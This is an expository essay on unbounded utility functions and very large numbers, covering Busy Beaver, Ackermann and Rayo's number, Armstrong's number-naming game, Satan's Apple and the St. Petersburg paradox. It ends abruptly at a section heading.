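# Unbounded utility and very large numbers: regret, priors and the case for a bound

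## What is unbounded utility, and how large are the numbers we can name?

An agent has unbounded utility if, for every finite number N, some possible outcome has utility above N or below −N for that agent. This seems harmless on ordinary scales, because a longer happy life is better than a shorter one and no particular length stands out as the point where the gains must stop. Very large numbers cause problems. For example, an agent free to name the size of its own prize will regret any number it names. The effects of these problems depend partly on how fast utility grows with the quantity in question, and the relevant growth rates range from that of the logarithm to those of functions that no computer can calculate.

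### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. To compare two options, the agent calculates the expected utility of each by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. It prefers the option with the higher expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if following this rule. The numbers therefore describe how the agent would choose, and need not measure pleasure or anything else in the agent's head.

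Suppose a doctor offers a patient two treatments. The safe one gives 7 more years of life for certain. The risky one gives 31 more years with probability ½, and otherwise none. The patient's utility for n more years is U(n) = log₂(1 + n), so U(0) = 0, U(7) = 3 and U(31) = 5. The safe treatment has expected utility 3 and the risky one has ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, so the patient takes the safe one. For a patient whose utility equals the number of years, the expected utilities are 7 and 15.5, so that patient takes the risky one.

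If we multiply all of the first patient's utilities by 10 and add 100, the three outcomes get 100, 130 and 150, and the treatments get 130 and 125. The patient's choice stays the same, as it would in any other gamble. The number 5 therefore means nothing by itself, and neither does the claim that 31 years are five thirds as good as 7, since the same division on the new scale gives 150/130. The ratio between differences does stay the same. The step from 7 years to 31 is two thirds as large as the step from 0 to 7 on both scales (2 against 3, or 20 against 30). We can infer this ratio from the patient's choices, because the patient is indifferent between the treatments exactly when the risky one succeeds with probability 0.6, that is, at odds of 3 to 2.

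Both patients agree about n, the number of years, but they assign it different utilities, U(n). A quantity such as years, lives or dollars is part of the outcome, and its utility depends on the agent. The two are easy to confuse because they happen to be equal for the second patient, but an astronomically large n can have a modest U(n).

### Bounded, unbounded, infinite

Utility is bounded if it never goes above one fixed finite number or below another. An agent with bounded utility can still always prefer more. With U(n) = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, every extra year is an improvement, but each improvement is half the previous one and the total never reaches 1. The first patient's utility, log₂(1 + n), also grows by less with each year, but it is unbounded. It reaches 1,000 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, and a large enough n takes it past any higher number. Rescaling cannot turn a bounded function into an unbounded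 one or the reverse, so the two kinds of function represent different preferences.

Infinite utility is different from unbounded utility. An agent has infinite utility if it assigns the value ∞ to some single outcome, such as the heaven of Pascal's wager. Half of ∞ is ∞, and so is a billionth of it, so a certainty of heaven and a one-in-a-billion chance of it have the same expected utility. Ratios of utility differences, the only meaningful quantities on a utility scale, are then no longer always defined. An agent with unbounded utility can instead assign every outcome a finite value, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. Any two outcomes then differ by a finite amount. With such utilities, a gamble can still have infinite expected utility, but only if it has infinitely many possible prizes.

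### Exponentials and arrows

Googology is the study and naming of very large finite numbers, many of them larger than any physical quantity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017), in *My Big Numbers talk at Festivaletteratura*, puts the number of atoms in a human body at about 10²⁸ and the number of particles in the observable universe at perhaps 10⁹⁰. On current physics, he says, no computation in our universe could ever involve more than about 10¹²² bits. A googol (10¹⁰⁰) lies between these last two figures, and a googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros) is far above both. Counts of possible arrangements quickly exceed these physical limits. Aaronson estimates that there are 10⁷⁰⁰ ways to fill the first page of a novel with grammatical English.

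One could go on to a googolplexplex and so forth, but Aaronson's advice is that whoever notices themselves repeating one operation should look for a new operation that does the repeating. Multiplication is repeated addition, and exponentiation is repeated multiplication. Tetration is repeated exponentiation. Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation continues the series, and Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, explain it as follows: a↑b is the ordinary power aᵇ, a↑↑b is a tower of b copies of a, each the exponent of the one below, and every further arrow repeats the operation before it. With threes:

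- 3↑3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3) = 3↑↑7,625,597,484,987

The last of these, often typed 3^^^3, is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. A tower of three threes equals 7,625,597,484,987. With four threes, the value has about 3.6 trillion digits, and with five, the number of digits itself has trillions of digits. Even the tower itself is too tall for anyone to write out. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*, a tower of ten million tens in 12-point type would be about 25 miles long. At the same type size, the tower of threes would stretch about forty times the distance to the moon.

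Ackermann's function goes further by letting the number of arrows grow. The version in Aaronson's survey *The Busy Beaver Frontier* uses an endless series of functions, each built by repeating the one before. Function 0 adds one to its input. Each later function takes an input n, starts from 1 and applies the previous function n + 1 times. Function 1 therefore turns n into n + 2, and function 2 turns it into 2n + 3. A(n) is the result of applying function n to n. The first few values are small, with A(1) = 3, A(2) = 7 and A(3) = 61. Then A(4) = 2↑↑7 − 3, which already exceeds a googolplex, and A(5) = 2↑↑↑8 − 3. Each further step adds one more arrow, so the function eventually exceeds anything one can write with a fixed number of arrows. A computer could still calculate it, given enough time and memory.

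### Busy Beaver

The Busy Beaver function has no such recipe. Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 using Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape according to a finite table of states. Among the n-state machines that eventually halt when started on a blank tape, BB(n) is the number of steps taken by the one that runs longest. This maximum always exists because there are only finitely many n-state machines. Another version uses program length instead of states, and defines BB(k) as the largest number that a halting program of at most k bits can print. It grows in the same explosive way, and it suits priors that weight hypotheses by the length of their programs.

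BB outgrows every computable function, and Aaronson gives a short proof. Suppose a machine with c states computes a function f. A larger machine can start from a blank tape, write n on it, compute f(n), and then idle for more than f(n) steps before halting. Writing n takes only about log n extra states, because n has about log n digits, so the larger machine has c plus a multiple of log n states. For all large enough n, that is fewer than n states. Since BB increases with n, BB(n) is then larger than f(n).

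BB(n) is also linked to Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general procedure can tell which programs halt. Anyone who could compute even an upper bound on BB(n) for every n would have such a procedure, because an n-state machine that was still running after that many steps would never halt.

People have worked out some individual values, however. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had settled BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the record. An online collaboration of mostly amateur mathematicians proved it in 2024, establishing that BB(5) = 47,176,870. As Blanchard and colleagues recount, the proof reduces some 16.7 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 that need checking and decides whether each one halts, all within Coq, a program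 that verifies proofs.

For BB(6) there are only lower bounds, and they have jumped several rungs of the ladder at a time. The record in 2010 was a number of some 36,500 digits. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz raised it to more than 10↑↑15. The collaboration's own page, bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, gives as the current champion a machine that a contributor known only as mxdys found in June 2025. It runs for more than

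10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10

steps, where the fractional height comes from an extension of the arrow notation. One reads this from the right. A tower of about eight tens gives the height of a second tower, and the value of that one gives the height of a third. Since 3↑↑↑3 has a mere 7.6 trillion storeys, BB(6) is far larger than 3↑↑↑3.

The exact value of BB(6) may stay out of reach, because finding it requires deciding whether a six-state machine nicknamed Antihydra ever halts. That question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in number theory. Aaronson also shows that any sound system of axioms can, even in principle, settle only finitely many values of BB. For ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the limit comes at 643 states or sooner, according to Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*.

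### Rayo's number, and what "nameable" means

In 2007 two philosophers, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, held a public duel in naming large numbers. According to Oxford University Press' *Really big numbers* (2017), each player had to explain unusual notation, avoid phrases like "the smallest number not mentioned so far", and use a new idea at every turn. *The (big) numbers game* (Golfouse, 2024) lists the moves, which went from 1 to a row of 1s, then to factorials, BB of a googol, and stronger relatives of Busy Beaver. Rayo won with the smallest number bigger than every finite number that an expression in the language of set theory can name using a googol symbols or fewer. BB itself can be defined in set theory with far fewer symbols than that, so Rayo's number is larger than BB of a googol, and the same definition with n symbols in place of a googol gives a function of n that outgrows BB.

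The words "bigger than every" make this number so large. Roy T. Cook left them out of his Oxford University Press post and instead defined the least number that no such expression describes. Commenters pointed out that this number is comparatively tiny. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are only about a googolplex expressions of the permitted length, so at least one number no larger than roughly a googolplex has no description. Cook agreed and left the mistake in the post as a lesson.

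Rayo's definition may not pick out a number at all. Rayo had to use second-order logic to talk about everything that the language of set theory can name, because that language could not do so itself. Aaronson objects that the answer might then depend on questions about infinite sets that the usual axioms leave open, such as the Continuum Hypothesis. In the online discussion of his *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson reports that Rayo accepts this, given Aaronson's stricter standards for what counts as well defined. The objection is less worrying for someone who thinks that every statement about sets is true or false regardless of axioms. BB avoids the issue because each machine either halts or does not.

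The step outside the language also keeps Rayo's number clear of the Berry paradox. "The least number that cannot be described in less than twenty syllables" appears to describe that number in fewer than twenty. The paradox requires a single language that is used both to name numbers and to define which numbers it can name. A number is nameable only relative to a notation, and one has to fix the notation first.

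Once it is fixed, what could it mean for something to grow "faster than any nameable number"? It cannot mean that some whole number lies beyond all names, since with enough paper one can write out the digits of any of them. It has to be a claim about functions. A notation has finitely many symbols, so one can list all the functions it defines as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Now let

g(n) = 1 + the largest of f₁(n), f₂(n), …, fₙ(n).

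From n = 1 on, g is above f₁, from n = 2 on it is above f₂, and so on for every function on the list, so the notation cannot define g. A utility function can grow faster than any nameable number in the sense that it eventually exceeds every function that a stated notation can define. BB does this for the functions that computer programs can compute, and Rayo's function does it for those that first-order set theory can define. A richer notation can define g, but there are other functions that it cannot define. Aaronson describes one such extension, a "super" Busy Beaver function for machines that can consult an oracle on whether ordinary machines halt. It outgrows BB as thoroughly as BB outgrows the computable functions, and one can repeat the construction.

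### The ladder upside down

Each function on the ladder has an inverse, and the faster the function grows, the flatter its inverse. For a function F that keeps rising, let the inverse at n be the largest whole number k for which F(k) is no larger than n. The ordinary logarithm undoes exponentiation in this way, except that it also takes values between the whole numbers. The iterated logarithm undoes tetration: it counts how many times one can take the logarithm of n before the result drops below 1. The inverse Ackermann function is the largest k for which A(k) does not exceed n. Here are their values, with logarithms to base 10:

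| Quantity n | Logarithm | Iterated logarithm | Inverse Ackermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A googol | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| A googolplex | a googol | 3 | 3 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | about 0.48 × 3↑↑7,625,597,484,986 | 7,625,597,484,986 | 4 |

(Computer scientists usually round up instead of down, which adds one to every entry in the last two columns.)

The logarithm, economists' usual model of caution about money, does little to shrink numbers of this size. It removes one level from a tower of exponents, so the logarithm of 3↑↑↑3 is still too large to write out. The iterated logarithm counts the levels in the tower. The inverse Ackermann function hardly changes with the number of levels and depends mainly on the number of arrows.

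The inverse of Busy Beaver grows even more slowly in the long run. The proof for BB(5) and the lower bound for BB(6) give its exact values for the same quantities, counting states: 4 at a million, and 5 at a googol, a googolplex and 3↑↑↑3. The inverse of BB eventually stays below any computable function that never decreases and grows without limit, however slowly that function grows. This follows from the earlier proof, applied to inverse functions. An agent with this utility function could not in general calculate its own utilities, because finding the points where they rise would amount to computing BB.

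All four inverses are unbounded, because each reaches k at n = F(k). So no amount of this kind of flattening makes an unbounded utility function bounded.

The utility functions in the table's last two columns are inverse-googological, meaning that each is the inverse of a fast-growing function F and rises by one only when the quantity reaches the next value of F. For example, an agent that values years of life by the inverse Ackermann function assigns utility 3 to both a million years and a googolplex years, so it would give up nothing to get the googolplex instead of the million. It also wouldn't care about adding to those years, or squaring them, until they reached 2↑↑7 − 3, where its utility becomes 4. Its utility next rises, to 5, at 2↑↑↑8 − 3. Since equal differences in utility have equal weight in a gamble, this agent is indifferent between 2↑↑7 − 3 years for certain and a coin flip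 between 61 years (utility 3) and 2↑↑↑8 − 3 years (utility 5).

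## Why does an agent regret every number it names?

*Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* (Stuart Armstrong, 2013) describes a game for an immortal player. The player names any natural number to Omega, an imaginary being with whatever powers the puzzle needs, and receives that much utility. Omega also makes up for any utility the player loses by working out the number and saying it, so the player loses nothing by choosing a longer number. Then Omega leaves for good. A later post on the same puzzle, *The Number Choosing Game*, adds that the player must finish saying the number to get any utility, so reciting nines forever earns none.

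Utility only measures how the player ranks outcomes, so Omega can only give the player n units of utility by bringing about an outcome to which the player assigns utility n. If the player's utility were bounded, no such outcome would exist for numbers above the bound.

No answer is best, because whatever number n the player names, they could just as easily have named n + 1 and received one more unit.

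A player's regret is normally the utility of the best alternative minus the utility of the number named. Here there is no best alternative, so we take the least upper bound of the differences. Someone who named a million would have gained 999 million more utility by naming a billion, and nearly a googol more by naming a googol. These differences have no upper limit, so the regret is infinite. It is also infinite for someone who named a googolplex and ended up far better off, so regret measured this way can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

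### How the growth of utility changes the regret

Now let Omega pay in years of life, so that naming n earns n years, which have utility U(n) for the player. If U has no upper bound, then some longer life beats the chosen one by more than any given amount. Regret is infinite for every such U, however fast or slowly it grows. The growth rate does affect how much the player loses by naming n when n + 1 was available:

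| Number named | Loss if U(n) = n | Loss if U(n) = BB(n), counting states | Loss if U is the inverse Ackermann function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 86 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 47,176,763 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 | 0 |

One can rescale any of these functions, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. If U(n) = n, each year is worth as much as the one before. For the Busy Beaver player, the fifth year is worth about 550,000 times as much as the fourth.

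No computable function bounds the Busy Beaver player's losses. Suppose a computable function f did, so that BB(n + 1) − BB(n) never exceeded f(n). Then BB(n) would be at most 1 + f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n − 1). That sum is computable, but BB outgrows every computable function, so no such f exists. Any computable f must also fail as a bound infinitely often, because if it failed at only finitely many n, raising it at those places would give a computable bound. So there are infinitely many n at which a player who names BB(n) instead of BB(n + 1) loses more than A(n), where A is the Ackermann function.

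No one has proved that every step is enormous, so some of the later ones may be fairly small. Aaronson asks, as an open problem, whether BB(n + 1) is larger than 2 to the power BB(n) for all large enough n, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Busy Beaver Frontier* lists this as a conjecture.

The inverse Ackermann player rarely has reason to regret not naming the next number up, because this utility function stays flat over long stretches. For example, a googolplex has the same utility as nearly every larger number that a person would reach by ordinary arithmetic, although only finitely many larger numbers share that utility and infinitely many have a higher one.

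A new notation does make a difference. Naming 3↑↑↑3 raises the player's utility from 3 to 4, naming 3↑↑↑↑3 raises it to 5, and each further arrow adds one more. A player who thinks of specifying the number of arrows, and asks for a googol of them, gets a utility of a googol plus one. A player who stopped at four arrows will then regret not having thought of that.

The same holds if utility is the inverse of any fast-growing function F. Naming F(k) gives utility k, so a player who can name F(k) still has to choose k, as in Armstrong's original game. A flatter utility function makes most improvements worthless, but regret remains infinite.

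### A bound limits regret without providing a best answer

In another of Armstrong's games, the player names a real number r greater than 0 and receives 1 − r. Naming r/2 would always have been better, so again there is no best answer, even though every possible utility is below 1. *The Number Choosing Game* has a similar variant, in which the player may name any number below 100. Naming 99.9 is better than naming 99, and 99.9999999 is better still.

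Armstrong concludes that such problems come from unbounded options, not unbounded utility. He is right about why neither game has a best choice, but the player's regret differs between them. When the payment is 1 − r, the least upper bound of the possible payments is 1, so the regret is exactly r. The player can make this as small as they like, but never zero. One reader of Armstrong's post proposed naming 1 divided by a huge Busy Beaver number and accepting the winnings. That is a sensible answer to this game, but the original game has no comparable answer because every number the player could name leaves infinite regret.

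The size of r also limits the risk a player would take. A player who already has 1 − r would not accept a risk of r or more of ending up with 0 for any other prize in the game. In the original game, a player who has n would accept a 99.9% risk of ending up with 0 for a prize of more than 1,000 times n.

A missing maximum and unbounded regret are therefore different problems, and bounding the utility function removes only the second. An unbounded utility function does not always cause either problem. If Omega accepts no number above a million, the player names a million and has nothing to regret, even if utility equals the number named. Regret can be infinite only if there are infinitely many options and utility has no upper bound among them.

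Even an agent that distinguishes only two outcomes can face a game with no best answer. In a game another reader suggested, the agent names a number n, then goes to Hell with probability 1/n and to Heaven otherwise. A larger n is always better, so the agent regrets whatever number it names, but only by 1/n of the difference in utility between Heaven and Hell. The agent could avoid this regret by ignoring small enough differences in probability, but it would then violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

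Armstrong's refunds raise a difficulty in the bounded game. If the effort of specifying a tiny r could reduce the agent's utility by any amount, Omega would have to be able to restore any amount. A reader objected that this comes close to bringing unbounded utility back in. It is simpler to assume that naming a number doesn't reduce the agent's utility.

### Heaven, wine and apples

In related puzzles the player faces one small decision after another, and always choosing the better option leads to disaster. Armstrong describes a dead person whom God offers two days in Heaven later in exchange for one day in Hell now. After that comes Purgatory forever, which is exactly midway between the two. The deal is good, so the person accepts. The next evening God offers it again, with the new days in Heaven added to those already owed. It is still a good deal, so the person accepts it every evening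 and spends eternity in Hell.

If a day in Hell counts as −1 and a day in Heaven as +1, then accepting for N days and stopping is worth −N + 2N = N. This is the naming game with days in place of words, so again no N is best. But someone who never stops faces losses that grow forever, instead of getting nothing as they would in the naming game.

The philosopher John Pollock posed a gentler version in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever, so when should its owner drink it? The wine will always be better tomorrow, but an owner who always waits never drinks it. This is true even if the quality is bounded. Suppose the wine scores 100 − 100/t points after t years. After a thousand years it scores 99.9, and a sensible owner could drink it with little regret, but one who only compares this year with the next would still keep waiting.

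*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) adds the case of Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden; otherwise, nothing bad happens. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) makes the first piece half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on, and gives each piece a utility equal to its size. Expulsion has a utility of −10. Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so all the offers are over within two minutes.

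Eve first considers the piece that is half the apple. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will lose the Garden whether or not she takes this one. If she takes only finitely many of the others, one more won't make her lose it. Either way, she is better off by ½ if she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by taking none.

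Eve's utilities stay between −10 and 1, so a bound on utility doesn't protect her. Arntzenius and colleagues consider the case where she must decide about all the pieces at once, and find the error in the step from "each piece is worth taking, whatever I do about the others" to "I should take every piece". The step is valid with finitely many pieces, because some overall choice is then best, and any choice that left out a worthwhile piece could be improved by adding it. This argument needs a best overall choice, and there may not be one when the pieces are infinite in number. If Eve takes the first k pieces and stops, she gets 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. This is the bounded naming game with r = 2⁻ᵏ, so she can make her regret very small by taking, say, the first million pieces.

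### Binding oneself in advance

When Satan offers the pieces one after another, Eve can decide at the start to stop after a million. But when the next piece comes, taking it is again better than refusing it, and nothing forces her to stick to her decision. If she could bind herself irrevocably, she would choose where to stop and stay in the Garden, though there would still be no best place to stop.

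If she cannot bind herself, Arntzenius and colleagues argue that what she should do depends on what she believes about her later choices. If she is confident that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. If she is sure that her present choice has no influence on the later ones, they hold that she is rationally required to take every piece, and so lose the Garden.

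To make this less shocking, they replace Eve with an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 cares only about Eve's interests and cannot affect what the others do. Piece 37 is good for Eve whatever the others advise, so the adviser recommends taking it, and the others do the same for their own pieces. No adviser has made a mistake, yet Eve is expelled from the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues think a lone Eve is in the same position, reasoning soundly but lacking a useful ability.

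The ability has to be extremely reliable. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if Eve has a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping and taking each later piece, independently of the others, then over infinitely many pieces she is certain to take infinitely many.

Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding". It could be an extra option, like a button that settles all of Eve's later choices at once, or it could be willpower, the capacity to make a plan and carry it out. Willpower alone does not help someone who follows standard decision theory, because under that theory Eve should take piece 1,000,001 when she reaches it. She could keep to her plan only by abandoning the theory.

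Arntzenius and colleagues defend the theory with the principle that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham also rejects this defence, arguing that the principle would change the verdict in several other disputes about decision theory, and that it resembles an earlier appeal to randomised choices and has similar problems. The objection seems fair to me if a theory should guide agents as they are, since knowing that a button would be useful does not help Eve if she has none.

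Philosophers often argue that certain preferences are irrational because someone could use them as a money pump, by offering the agent a series of trades that each look good but together leave the agent worse off. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, point out that agents like Eve can be exploited this way although their preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that if binding and similar remedies fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

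### What should the player say?

*The Number Choosing Game* defines a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises utility, and concludes that no such agent could exist in the game. Someone who names 2 is more rational than someone who names 1, and so on without end. Several readers objected that the conclusion follows from the definition alone. One compared the game to linear programming, the standard method for finding the best plan under constraints. A linear programming solver finds an optimum, finds that no plan meets the constraints, or reports that the problem is unbounded. Nobody considers the method defective for giving the third result, so a rational player could likewise report that there is no best number.

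But the player still has to name something. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest ranking the choices instead of asking which one is rational. If God offers someone a life of any finite length, asking for two years is better than asking for one, and one is better than none. If utility is bounded, they can add the vague advice to pick a very large number, because that gets close to the upper bound. If utility equals the length of life, there is no upper bound to get close to, so the advice is empty unless one stipulates some threshold.

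*Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, a sequel to *The Number Choosing Game*, describes a case in which naming a higher number would save more people. Whatever number the player names, they could have done better by naming a higher one, so they can't treat all numbers as equally good. But because this is true of every number, it can't make any particular choice irrational unless every choice is.

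Meacham adopts a threshold rule, known as satisficing. If some option maximises expected utility, the agent must choose one that does. If no option does but the expected utilities have a least upper bound, the agent may choose any option within 1/10ⁿ of a unit of that bound, for some large n. If there is no upper bound, the agent may choose any option worth at least 10ⁿ units. Meacham uses this rule for convenience, to be able to say what an agent ought to do, and mentions merely ranking the options as the alternative.

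If n = 100, the threshold in the unbounded case is a googol. A player whose utility equals the number of years must ask for at least a googol years. The Busy Beaver player may ask for 6, because BB(6) is far above a googol. The inverse Ackermann player has to ask for at least A(googol), which takes about a googol arrows to write. All three players still have infinite regret.

The threshold also depends on the scale. If we multiply the first player's utilities by a googol, that player's choices between gambles should stay the same, but now asking for a single year is enough. With a bounded function, we could avoid this by expressing the tolerance as a share of the range, such as a billionth of the distance between the worst outcome and the upper bound. An unbounded function has no such range. We could still fix a unit, such as the difference between one year of life and none, but we would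 have to stipulate both the unit and the number of units ourselves.

### The player as a finite machine

Armstrong looks for the limit in the player. Someone who obeys the laws of nature and has an hour to think about God's offer can consider only finitely many plans, such as refusing at once, accepting until day N, refusing each day with some fixed probability, or thinking for another hour. Each plan's expected utility depends on the person's willpower, and a finite list always has a best member. A person who never sticks to plans should refuse the first deal.

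Now suppose that the player's whole policy is a program of at most k bits, with unlimited scratch paper. The relevant Busy Beaver function then measures program size in bits instead of states. *Evolving Busy Beavers* (2025) specifies that this version requires a universal programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. By definition, the largest number such a player can name is BB(k). A program that names BB(k) is therefore the best policy, and a player with any other halting policy has finite regret when we compare it only with policies of at most k bits.

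Armstrong himself writes about finite-state machines. A machine with m bits of memory and no scratch paper has only 2ᵐ possible configurations. If it gets the same offer every day, then once a configuration recurs, everything after it repeats, so a machine that ever refuses must do so within its first 2ᵐ days in Hell. This limit is much lower than the Busy Beaver limit, which applies only if the machine has unlimited scratch paper.

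The player cannot compute which k-bit program is best, because anyone with a method that worked for every k could run the winning programs and read off the values of BB, which is uncomputable. The problem is serious even in small cases. Suppose a person in Hell resolves to accept God's deals until the six-state machine Antihydra halts. Nobody knows whether it halts. This may be an excellent policy if it does, but otherwise the person stays in Hell forever.

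A program that certainly halts, such as one that computes a value of the Ackermann function, is safer. But if the player uses any computable rule to turn k into a safe number g(k), the regret, BB(k) − g(k), is finite but outgrows every computable function of k, because BB does. Armstrong accepts that some agents will do far better than others purely by chance. He advises estimating the largest whole number one can compute and store, and enduring that many days.

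One reader objected that looking for limits in memory or computing power avoids the real problem. The objection is correct for a player without such limits, and Armstrong agrees that God, or any being able to compute the uncomputable, would have no solution. It seems to me too strong for a finite player, because there is an answer to what that player should do even though no number is best.

That answer also depends on what Omega accepts as a name. In Armstrong's sequel, *Higher than the most high*, two players compete to name the higher integer for a prize of one unit. If a player could name a Busy Beaver number, such as "BB of a googol", Omega would have to do a calculation that the player could not. A reply in the discussion therefore forbids these numbers but allows arrow notation. Another reader suggests that Omega accept only programs in a specified language, which would also exclude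 "my opponent's number plus one".

The limit of BB(k) assumes the program makes no random choices. Armstrong reports in the sequel that Wei Dai found a player can do better in the original game if allowed to use chance. The player writes a 1, then flips a coin repeatedly, adding a zero for each head and stopping at the first tail. The instructions are short and any number that results is finite, but the expected utility is infinite.

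## Why can a gamble be worth more than every prize it might pay?

In Wei Dai's version of the naming game, the player names 1 with probability ½, 10 with probability ¼, 100 with probability ⅛ and so on, so the prizes grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Nicolaus Bernoulli described gambles of this kind in a letter of 1713. In the standard version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2ᵏ if this takes k flips. This is the St. Petersburg gamble, named after the journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel later published a solution.

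The probability that the first head comes on flip k is 2⁻ᵏ, and the prize is $2ᵏ. Each possible length of the game therefore adds 2⁻ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 1 dollar to the expected winnings, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞. A player whose utility equals the number of dollars should pay any sum they own to play once. But they have a ¾ chance of winning $4 or less, and only about a 1 in 524,000 chance of winning more than a million dollars.

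### Bernoulli's answer

Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, translated in 1954), imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats. Bernoulli thinks the man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The value of a gamble must then depend on the utility of the prizes to the person who receives them. Bernoulli supposes that a small gain dx adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth x a person already has, so utility grows by b dx/x for some constant b. Adding up these increases makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth.

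With logarithms to base 2, the prize 2ᵏ has utility k. The expected utility of the gamble is then

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2,

which is the utility of $4. This calculation leaves out the money that the player already has. Bernoulli took the logarithm of total wealth, which makes the gamble worth more to richer people, but never infinitely much. On that version, someone with $1,000 would pay about $11 to play and a millionaire about $21.

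Gabriel Cramer had suggested two similar remedies in 1728. One was to let utility grow as the square root of the winnings. The other was to treat all sums above some very large one as equally good, which amounts to a bound on utility.

### Menger's construction

Bernoulli's answer works for these prizes, but larger prizes bring the problem back. The mathematician Karl Menger showed this in *The role of uncertainty in economics* (largely finished by 1923, published in 1934 and reprinted in 1979). His construction works for any utility function U with no upper bound. For every k there is some prize xₖ with U(xₖ) of at least 2ᵏ, because otherwise 2ᵏ would be an upper bound. The gamble pays xₖ with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Each possible prize adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. If U has no lower bound, a similar gamble over losses has an expected utility of −∞.

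The prizes needed depend on how fast utility grows. Here are some of them for three of the slow functions introduced earlier, with logarithms to base 10:

| First head on flip | Probability | Utility of the prize | Prize if U is the logarithm | Prize if U is the iterated logarithm | Prize if U is the inverse Ackermann function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 100 | 10↑↑2, or ten billion | A(2) = 7 |
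| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 10,000 | 10↑↑4 | A(4) = 2↑↑7 − 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 100 million | 10↑↑8 | A(8), which takes six arrows to write |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 followed by 1,024 zeros | 10↑↑1,024 | A(1,024), which takes 1,022 arrows |

Suppose an agent values years of life by the iterated logarithm, so that a tower of m tens has utility m. The right prize on flip k is then a tower of 2ᵏ tens. Half the time the agent gets ten billion years, a quarter of the time a tower of four tens, and so on. In each of the last three columns, the expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, exactly as for someone who values every dollar equally. A flatter but still unbounded utility function only makes the required prizes larger. A bound blocks the construction because some of the required prizes don't exist. If U never exceeds 1,000, for example, no prize has the utility of 1,024 needed for flip 10.

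If utility grows fast enough, a gamble with a modest expected payoff can have infinite expected utility. Suppose an agent assigns n years of life a utility of BB(n), the busy beaver number for n-state Turing machines, and gets k years with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Its life expectancy is two years. But the first four possibilities add 0.5, 1.5, about 2.6 and about 6.7 to its expected utility, and the fifth adds about 1.5 million. The total is infinite because BB(k) exceeds 2ᵏ for all large enough k.

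Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, claims that Menger made a mathematical mistake. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, losing everything means an infinite loss of utility, so the player will refuse to pay some prices. In Menger's own example, the worst result pays about 6.4 times the player's wealth. A player who borrowed to buy a ticket at about 7.4 times their wealth could therefore lose everything, so they would always pay less than that. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that Menger was instead asking how large a sure gain the player would accept in place of a free ticket. No finite sum is large enough, because its logarithm is finite and the ticket's expected utility is infinite. Varma is right that Menger's construction needs only this, while Peters' point concerns what a player with a limited fortune can afford to lose.

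Another objection is that nobody could honestly offer the gamble. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offered it a liar, since no bank has unlimited funds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that the expected value is still infinite if the player gives the offer some chance of being honest. If that chance is one in a trillion, each possible length of the game adds a trillionth to the expected value instead of 1, and infinitely many trillionths still add up to infinity.

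### Regret at every prize

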